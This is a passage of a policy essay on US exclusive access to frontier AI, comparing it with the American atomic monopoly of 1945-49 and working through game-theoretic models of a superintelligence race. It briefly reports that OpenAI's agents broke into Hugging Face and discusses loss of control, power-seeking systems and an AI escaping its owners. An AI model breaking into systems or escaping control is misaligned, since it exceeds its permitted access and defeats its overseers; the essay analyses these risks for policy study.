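It is hard to attribute any Chinese move to the June directive, because Chinese developers were already trying to catch up and many already published their models. The exclusion was also short, so the episode is weak evidence on whether exclusive access provokes a race. Still, the Chinese government has seen that the US government can withdraw a leading model worldwide in an evening, with a letter that cites Chinese military intelligence among its grounds. Chinese planners who relied on American AI for anything important would have good reason to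 stop.

### Published alternatives

The EU's powers over AI models are set out in published law, so a company knows in advance who may demand what, and on what legal grounds. According to RUSI, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act allow the EU's AI Office to require developers to supply information and documents, to evaluate their general-purpose models, and to appoint independent experts to do so.

The European code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and companies are reluctant to open their models to an office that can also regulate them. A friendly security agency running a voluntary scheme may be shown more. But a foreign government can read the European rules and judge whether they threaten it, which it cannot do when the threshold is classified.

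Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would make American practice more transparent. Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. The August framework has no process for reporting such incidents to the public, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier in the year.

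Conner calls the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address the problem. In the same essay, Conner proposes letting a president temporarily restrict a model if the government discloses the action and courts can review it, with a possible override by Congress. Anthropic made a similar request on the day of the directive, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

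The lack of rules caused problems in June. Anthropic released a model that officials had reportedly approved, but it became unavailable three days later, and Anthropic did not learn the details of the complaint until afterwards. Defenders lost a tool for up to 18 days while the parties worked out what the problem was. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not mean more national security, and that may be true of regulation in general. But a statute with a clear standard could have required the department to present its evidence before the models became unavailable, though it would not have prevented the disagreement about Fable's filters.

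A statute could also specify in advance which allies count as trusted partners. According to Conner, it was still unclear in October whether the framework let companies share their models with foreign governments at all.

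## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. This is the best-documented monopoly of a decisive weapon, so it is a good case, though only one, for checking how long exclusive access lasts, what the owner gains and how rivals respond. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the period for lessons about technologies such as AI. They advise readers to focus more on how officials reasoned than on the outcome, which one large shock could have changed.

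### From a shared project to an American secret

Britain was the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb, in September 1941. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that the British showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, because they thought they were ahead. A year later they lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join.

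The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 pooled British and American work on the bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent, and not to tell third parties about the project. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt never told anyone else in the American government about this second agreement.

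Congress ended the sharing with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed that August. An early version of the bill offered the prospect of some scientific exchange with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. One of the spies was a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project. The bill's section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

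The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear information secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that the data could be published safely. The Act also barred sharing information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. The government took ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could produce it. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for atomic weapons, and had to report such inventions to the commission.

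### The plan to give the monopoly up

While Congress was writing this law, the State Department was working out how to end the monopoly by agreement. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. One of the five was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

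The consultants assumed the monopoly could not last. Scientists all over the world knew the basic physics, and other states had an overwhelming incentive to develop atomic energy. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. They argued that if each state worked alone and in secret, the secrecy itself would be a constant source of fear.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that inspectors could not police national programmes. It proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could supply a bomb, leaving safer research and power generation to individual countries. The Authority would spread its plants among many nations. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and could respond using plants on their own. This would have restored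 the warning time that Jervis thought peaceful states need.

Under the plan, the United States would have handed over its knowledge and factories in stages, with the details of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to one year of a five-year effort. The State Department published the consultants' assurance to Americans that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway, so Soviet officials could read it too.

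Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as an early step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process before giving up much itself. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. States would punish violations under their own laws and keep the veto.

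Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the United States had rapidly demobilised its conventional forces and feared the Soviet troops in Europe, so it would not give up its bombs before controls existed. The Soviet Union would not open its mines and plants while only the United States had bombs. On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

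Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for it to fail. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up what hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet government had similar motives. Even the dispute over the veto probably mattered little, since the only real sanction against a great power was war.

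The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up his.

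### Forecasts of how long it would last

In September 1944 Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Most later forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were further off. The historian Michael Gordin collects many of them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

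| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 1952 to 1955, with a normal peacetime effort | 3 to 6 years too late |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| November 1945 | Groves again | 1960 to 1965, if the work was completely secret | 11 to 16 years too late |
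| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | 1947 | Almost 2 years too early |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | About 4 years too late |

People with the most access to secrets tended to make the worst forecasts. Groves knew, as most other forecasters did not, that an Anglo-American trust he directed had gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. War on the Rocks reports that industrialists strengthened his confidence. One estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a single type of plant. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints in 1945.

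Groves was right that shortages of ore and industry would slow the Soviet project most. But he underestimated how much Stalin would take from an impoverished population and the factories of occupied Europe to overcome them. The 97% figure also covered only known uranium. Hardly anyone had looked for the metal before the war because it had few uses, and Soviet prospectors found more.

The CIA relied too heavily on the same control. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes a source in a German chemical works who reported in 1947 that it was shipping about 30 tons of a purified metal to the Soviet Union each month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year, and metal that pure had no use except in processing uranium. The shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts trusted the geological surveys, decided that the Soviets could not have that much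 ore, and kept their forecast. They repeated it on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

Restricting exports and hoarding materials can mislead the state that does it. The Americans slowed the Soviet atomic project, then took the strength of their controls as evidence that the project could not be going well.

### What the monopoly bought

The monopoly gave the United States a head start in numbers, with its stockpile growing from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The American hold on uranium significantly hampered the Soviet project, according to Gordin, although nobody can say how many months this added. The bomb also let the United States bring its soldiers home while keeping a counterweight to the Soviet army.

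Some of the clearest American gains came from concessions by Britain, an ally. In negotiations that began in 1947, the British gave up their right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and part of their uranium, when American factories were critically short of it. In return they got a limited flow of technical information, which soon stopped.

The bomb won few concessions from Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe report that James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, came to favour international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping in negotiations with the Soviets. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe during the monopoly, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have deterred something worse. CIA analysts judged at the time that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, but an attack could have been unlikely either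 because the bomb deterred Stalin or because he did not want one.

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years, but it could not dictate terms even in Berlin. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had predicted in 1941 that whoever owned a plant for making bomb material could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". But the United States had too few bombs for most of those four years, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war. A more ruthless government might have got more out of the monopoly. Still, the history is a reason to doubt that a new weapon will bring dominance as soon as one state has it.

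When the monopoly ended, the United States tried to regain its lead. On 31 January 1950, four months after telling the public about the Soviet test, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The Americans tested one in November 1952. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the Soviet Union exploded its first thermonuclear weapon nine months later. It tested a more advanced one in November 1955, so the second American lead lasted either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

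### Did exclusion cause the Soviet and British bombs?

The Atomic Energy Act cannot have caused the Soviet programme. Soviet scientists had begun to work out the physics in the middle of the war, and Stalin ordered the crash effort a year before Truman signed the Act. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had supplied significant details of the American work. Moscow already had much of what it needed when Congress made passing on such information punishable by death.

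Wartime secrecy is a more plausible cause. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate before an arms race began. Bush and Conant also warned that excessive secrecy could lead to one. Churchill persuaded Roosevelt to reject Bohr's ideas. Stalin knew about the project from his spies anyway, and could see that his allies were hiding it from him. An early, open offer to negotiate would at least have removed that grievance.

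Greater openness would not have removed the main motive for the Soviet programme, which was that another state had the bomb. Secrecy added little to that motive. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet project accelerated after the United States used atomic weapons against Japan. Stalin would have had the same reason to want a bomb if he had first learned of it from an official letter, and fuller sharing would probably have given him one sooner. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the United Nations in October 1946 that one side's atomic bombs might be met with atomic bombs from the other.

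The British case is harder to judge. British planning for plutonium began in September 1945. In November Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. On 18 December ministers authorised a plutonium reactor, according to a British Academy timeline. All this happened before the Act. Cherwell had argued in 1941 that, however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be completely at the neighbour's mercy.

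Ministers decided to make a weapon only after the Act had cut them off. At a meeting in October 1946, the chancellor of the exchequer and the president of the Board of Trade objected that Britain could not afford another nuclear plant, which would cost £30 million to £40 million over five years. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", as an official who was there recalled decades later. Ministers made the final decision at a secret meeting on 8 January 1947, with the main economic ministers absent. Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

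*What's the Context?* (2022), by a British government historian, lists other motives, including prestige, fear of the Soviet Union and the hope of industrial recovery. But NATO was still two years away, and Britain had no guarantee that American bombs would protect it, so it could be sure of a deterrent only by building its own.

Britain would probably have wanted a bomb in any case, but exclusion from the American program removed the cheaper option of relying on a shared arsenal and gave Bevin an answer to colleagues worried about the cost. Exclusion therefore did more to bring about the British bomb than the Soviet one, even though Britain was the country the United States had least reason to fear. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

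### Sharing with Britain returns in 1958

Distrust of British security gave American officials a serious reason to keep Britain out. Fuchs's exposure in early 1950 proved them right and ended what remained of the talks on a joint programme. A year later Donald Maclean fled to Moscow. He had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington until 1948, and had himself told the Americans that Britain was going to build the bomb. Yet Fuchs had acquired his most valuable material at Los Alamos, inside the American project, and cutting off Britain in 1946 did nothing to recover it.

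The restrictions loosened slowly. Public Law 235, which Congress passed in 1951, let officials share certain restricted data with other nations. President Eisenhower thought the 1946 Act unreasonable towards NATO allies, but Britain gained few practical benefits at first. Britain decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb and successfully tested one in November 1957. By then the Soviet Union had launched the first Sputnik satellites, and American leaders suddenly felt vulnerable. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan took the opportunity to propose that the two countries pool their efforts. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect that August, twelve years after the Act.

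*Title 42* of the US Code now makes some exchanges of weapons data depend on the ally's own "progress in the development of atomic weapons". This protects secrets, since a state that can already build a bomb has less to learn. It also rewards allies for developing their own weapons, which exclusion was supposed to prevent. Britain regained its access after spending heavily to show that it could manage without it, and other allies could conclude that the same approach would work for them.

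### How well the comparison fits AI

People who compare AI with the bomb take different lessons from these years. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began in 1957 with modest powers and outlasted Baruch's more ambitious plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI regulation campaign group ControlAI, attributes that plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and proposes agreements that would make giving it up easier. Generous and colleagues use the early nuclear era mainly to show how much defence may have to change because of AI. The IAEA example is sound but less reassuring than it looks, because by the time the agency started work, three countries already had hydrogen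 bombs or were about to.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has well-known limits. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend it because the nuclear case is the fullest record of hostile superpowers learning to verify each other's promises. But they repeat three differences noted by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead the development of AI, AI is digital while bombs are physical, and AI changes too fast for slow negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe list more. Most of these differences suggest that a monopoly of AI would be shorter and harder to maintain than the atomic one.

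In 1946 the US government owned the bombs, the nuclear material and the factories, so Congress could close off the whole field with one law. Today companies own the AI models and sell access to the public. A government that wants exclusive access has to persuade those companies, compel them or build its own models. Even then, restrictions can block more people than intended, as when the June 2026 order against foreign users also shut out Americans.

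Soviet spies shortened the American atomic monopoly by stealing bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build a nuclear industry to use them. A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it, so theft could end an AI monopoly in a day.

Before the war, uranium was used mostly in yellow pigment, and in the 1940s nobody knew what nuclear power would be worth, so secrecy by default did little visible harm to the American economy. AI, by contrast, is already a major commercial technology. A similar secrecy law for AI that covered everything useful to a weapons designer would restrict a good deal of ordinary chemistry, engineering and software.

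AI has no equivalent of uranium. The closest thing to a scarce material is the advanced chip. A state cannot discover a supply of chips as it might discover uranium ore, but a determined state can learn to make them. Models can also become more efficient and need fewer chips, whereas better algorithms could not make up for the Soviets' shortage of uranium. Even control of 97% of the known uranium supply only delayed the Soviet bomb.

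AI is changing faster than atomic weapons did in the 1940s. Baruch's negotiations took six and a half months, from June to December 1946. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models in cyber ability by about the same length of time. If negotiations over AI took as long as Baruch's, then by the time they ended, anyone would be able to download models with about the same cyber ability as those that led when the talks began.

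Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that an AI race could be harder to stop than a nuclear race because it has no obvious plateau. Once a state can be sure of striking back, more nuclear weapons add little, so a nuclear race has a natural point at which to level off.

A rival's progress is also harder to see in AI. American officials detected the Soviet atomic test within weeks, and later inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons it gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors have no comparable test for AI. The analysts of the 1940s had only one rival to watch and already knew in detail how to build a bomb, but most of their forecasts were still wrong by years. Gordin thinks today's forecasters of artificial general intelligence face a harder task because they cannot specify exactly what they are predicting.

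The comparison works better for the weapons that AI helps to design than for AI itself. A new warhead still needs plutonium, and even the American laboratories that now design test vehicles with AI are short of factories to process it. A rival that copied a warhead design would face much the same delays as Stalin and might need years to catch up, but it could start using a copied AI model as soon as it had the computers.

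## The argument that a race for superintelligence defeats itself

Supporters of a race for superintelligence expect AI to bring the United States the dominance that its atomic monopoly did not. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for entering such a race are also reasons to stay out of it.

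The argument starts from what the racers already believe and works out what else follows. It includes no estimate of how soon superintelligence might arrive or how hard it would be to control. It therefore has no force against someone who expects AI to bring only ordinary advantages, and it is not an objection to a government that just wants to stay ahead in technology generally.

### What a racer has to believe

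A government has reason to race if it believes both that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage (Katzke and Futerman call it a decisive military advantage) and that its rivals understand this and will act on it. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and care most about their own survival.

Anyone who races for superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage must assume that the advantage would come suddenly and overcome nuclear deterrents. If AI improved armies gradually, rivals could keep up with programmes of their own, or see that they were losing and interfere in time. It is doubtful that any technology could provide such an advantage, but the argument assumes that one could.

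### War before anyone wins

A nuclear-armed rival with the same beliefs would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres and chip factories while its own deterrent still worked, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but the data centres, power supplies and staff would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

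Their answer to the first possibility is a little too quick, because a government might race now, expecting its rival to recognize the importance of superintelligence only later. But it would then have to finish before the rival noticed, so it would again face the problem of keeping the project secret.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If the rival can steal the work, the United States spends money on a lead it cannot keep, but if the rival cannot steal it, an attack becomes more tempting. Moving the project to a few heavily guarded sites makes it harder to steal but also easier to destroy in one strike.

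Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. Bombing data centres also might not end the programme. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

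A war could start without a planned attack on the AI programme. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they were stronger and expect to win a confrontation. A state that was falling behind might also hand more of its nuclear decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" retaliatory launch system.

### Losing control of the system

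Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the racers' own beliefs imply it would be both more harmful and more likely. A system that could defeat the strongest armies could also destroy its owner if it stopped obeying. The advantage would arrive suddenly only if AI improved very quickly, perhaps by doing its own research. Methods of control that worked on one version might then fail on the next, leaving little time to develop new ones. Competition makes this worse by drawing people and computing power away from safety research.

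This is the third danger in the "triple risk" named in the title of the paper by Rendall and colleagues. The other two, losing the race and starting a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Such surveys collect opinions about something nobody has observed, but a government does not need certainty to take a risk of that size seriously.

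### Power at home

If the project succeeded and the system obeyed orders, some person or group would control it, such as a company, a project leader or part of the security services. That person or group would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a coup would become far easier and that courts and legislatures might no longer be able to restrain whoever controlled the system.

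This danger threatens the democracy that many American supporters of a race want to protect from an authoritarian China. A government could reduce the danger by dividing control of the system among several bodies. But a race encourages it to work fast and in secret, which is harder when control is divided.

### A game with a threshold

The danger of a race does not by itself make it rational to hold back, because a state that does so may still suffer a disaster caused by a rival. A simple game shows when holding back is rational. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. But if either races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster, such as a war or loss of control, that leaves both with −6 instead.

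A state that races alone can therefore expect 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*. The other results follow in the same way.

| What the two states do | Expected payoff to the first state | At *p* = 0 | At *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The first races alone | 4 − 10*p* | 4 | 2 |
| The second races alone | −6*p* | 0 | −1.2 |
| Both race | 1 − 7*p* | 1 | −0.4 |

If there is no risk of disaster, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This prisoner's dilemma underlies the popular argument that "if we don't build it, they will". The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that argument.

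Once *p* rises above 0.1, racing alone earns a state less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so it does best to hold back if the other state does. If the other state races, it still does best to race, because 1 − 7*p* is greater than −6*p* unless disaster is certain. The game now has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

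Let *q* be the probability that the rival shows restraint, and let *p*, the risk of disaster, be 0.2. Restraint then has an average payoff of 3*q* − 1.2(1 − *q*), and racing has one of 2*q* − 0.4(1 − *q*). The two are equal when 1.8*q* = 0.8, so restraint does at least as well as racing only if *q* is at least 4/9, or about 44%. For other values of *p*, the threshold is (1 − *p*)/(9*p*). A state must be 63% confident that its rival will show restraint if the risk of disaster is 15%, but only 26% confident if the risk is 30%.

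*The Manhattan Trap* uses more optimistic payoffs: 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. With those numbers, a state should restrain if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Nobody can measure the real payoffs, so the finding that a threshold exists is more reliable than any estimate of its value.

The calculation also assumes that both governments agree about the danger. A government that puts the risk of disaster at 5% will race whatever its rival does. If the rival expects this, its best response is to race too, even if it puts the risk at 20%.

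### What secrecy does to trust

Secret programmes can push a rival's confidence below the threshold for restraint even when the state that runs them is not racing. Suppose a government is 60% confident that its rival is restraining, then learns that the rival has moved its strongest AI onto classified computers. Suppose also that a racing state would do this 90% of the time and a restrained one 40% of the time, since it may have old warheads to maintain or codes to break. Out of 100 rivals, 24 of the 60 restrained ones and 36 of the 40 racing ones would use classified computers. Only 24 of those 60 users are restrained, so the government's confidence should fall to 40%. At a 20% risk of disaster, it now does better to race.

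The state with the classified computers can infer that its rival has lost confidence and may start to race, which gives it a reason to race too. Exclusive access makes this worse because it keeps out foreign customers and researchers who might otherwise have seen what the model could do. A rival can also count the June memorandum's promise of a lasting AI advantage as further evidence.

Modest verification could repair the damage. Suppose an inspection would catch a racing programme only one time in six. If it finds nothing, confidence that no such programme exists rises from 40% to 4/9, or about 44%. An inspection that would catch half of such programmes raises it to 57%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that treaty checks could work even if they were far from perfect.

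Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. By this reasoning, AI in general is a bad candidate for a treaty because it is so dual-use. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to check, since they believe only the very largest data centres could produce one, and other countries can see those from outside.

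Rendall and colleagues concede that this would change if developers could spread the training over many sites or needed much less computing power. In the long run, they expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A treaty based on counting data centres would therefore become less reliable over time. Even now, an inspector who found a large military computer might not be able to tell whether it was training a superintelligence or designing a test vehicle like Aires Tide.

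There is currently some reason for trust. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and there is little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation. Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips under certain conditions.

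This evidence comes from public behaviour, and a well-hidden programme would leave much the same record. The evidence should still raise an American estimate of *q* somewhat. It also suggests that Washington would be unwise to talk loudly of a race, because such talk could persuade Beijing to start one.

### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

The inspection in the example reveals whether a rival is racing, but knowing how far the rival has got can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To the researchers' surprise, it also grows as the teams learn more about each other, because a team that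 finds a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question one of the assumptions behind this. In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the best performance always wins, but real research involves luck. They therefore let the weaker side win sometimes. Each of two states starts with a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*, so every bit of safety slows it down. The first state wins with probability

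e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both. The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. Suppose two equally capable states start with *s* at 1, and one cuts its *s* to 0.8, accepting a one-in-five chance of disaster if it wins. If *m* is 1, the cut raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 55%, which is hardly worth the danger, but if *m* is 10, the chance rises to 88%.

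Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. Public information makes states more cautious when they turn out to be far apart, because neither gains much by taking risks, and less cautious when they turn out to be close. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In their account, races are less decisive when nobody knows which approach will work and more decisive when the technology improves on an existing one. Openness about progress might therefore help in the early years of AI research and do harm near the end, if two states are close and the remaining steps are clear.

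The model leaves out a lot. It has two states and a single contest, and it fixes capability at the start, so neither side can catch up by spying or buying more chips. But it explains why a treaty might reveal that no one is running a forbidden project while keeping secret how good each side's AI systems are.

Mistaken fear of a rival's progress has driven a weapons programme before. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's statement, published in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Better information might have prevented or at least delayed that race.

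The risk also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, finds that a lagging state will leave a risky technology alone until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as a wider gap lowering the risk when hostility is low and raising it when hostility is high. Exclusive access is meant to widen the gap with hostile states, so by this account it would raise the risk.

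Real people may not weigh the risks as carefully as the states in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in three versions of a game, each with a different maximum risk. Their choices varied with their position in the race, but neither the level of risk nor their own attitude to risk explained those choices well. The experiment differs from a race between states because the players were individuals and each bore the risk of their own choices. Even so, the result casts some doubt on any theory in which leaders restrain themselves once *p* passes a certain value.

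### RAND's two models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derived a threshold much like the one in the worked game. They assume that one of two countries will develop AGI, so restraint means a slower, more careful programme, whereas for Katzke and Futerman it means no superintelligence project at all. The country that arrives first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still arrives first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

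A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If the harm from the danger is less than this gain, both countries accelerate. If it is greater, mutual caution is stable, provided they can both settle on it.

Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Caution is then easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats loses those benefits when its rival retaliates. If both governments expect AGI next year, the threat of retaliation does little to deter cheating.

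*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, is more pessimistic. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma played once between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, a policy that some strategists recommend as a deterrent. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI or systems with the wrong goals.

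Repetition helps under the conditions that Abraham and colleagues describe but makes matters worse in Root's version, so two states will not necessarily behave well just because they will meet again. In both studies, the shared danger makes restraint possible. But the modellers chose the payoffs that represent this danger, so a government cannot learn its real size from game theory.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause becomes more stable as the winner's advantage shrinks. In its example game, cutting the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3.5 lowers the risk at which restraint becomes worthwhile from 10% to about 5%. Governments might shrink the winner's advantage by credibly promising to share the benefits of AI. Rivals can also share methods of keeping AI under control, since nobody gains if the other side's system escapes. Rendall and colleagues point out that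 the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### A lead that buys time for safety

The best argument for racing is that the danger of superintelligence is a reason to get there first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country needs a healthy lead, rather than a close race, to be able to slow down for safety at the critical moment while its rivals are still behind, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

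In the worked game, this means a lower *p* for a careful leader. If a state with a big lead could hold the risk to 5%, racing alone would be worth 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example in which a state would choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction, they will build.

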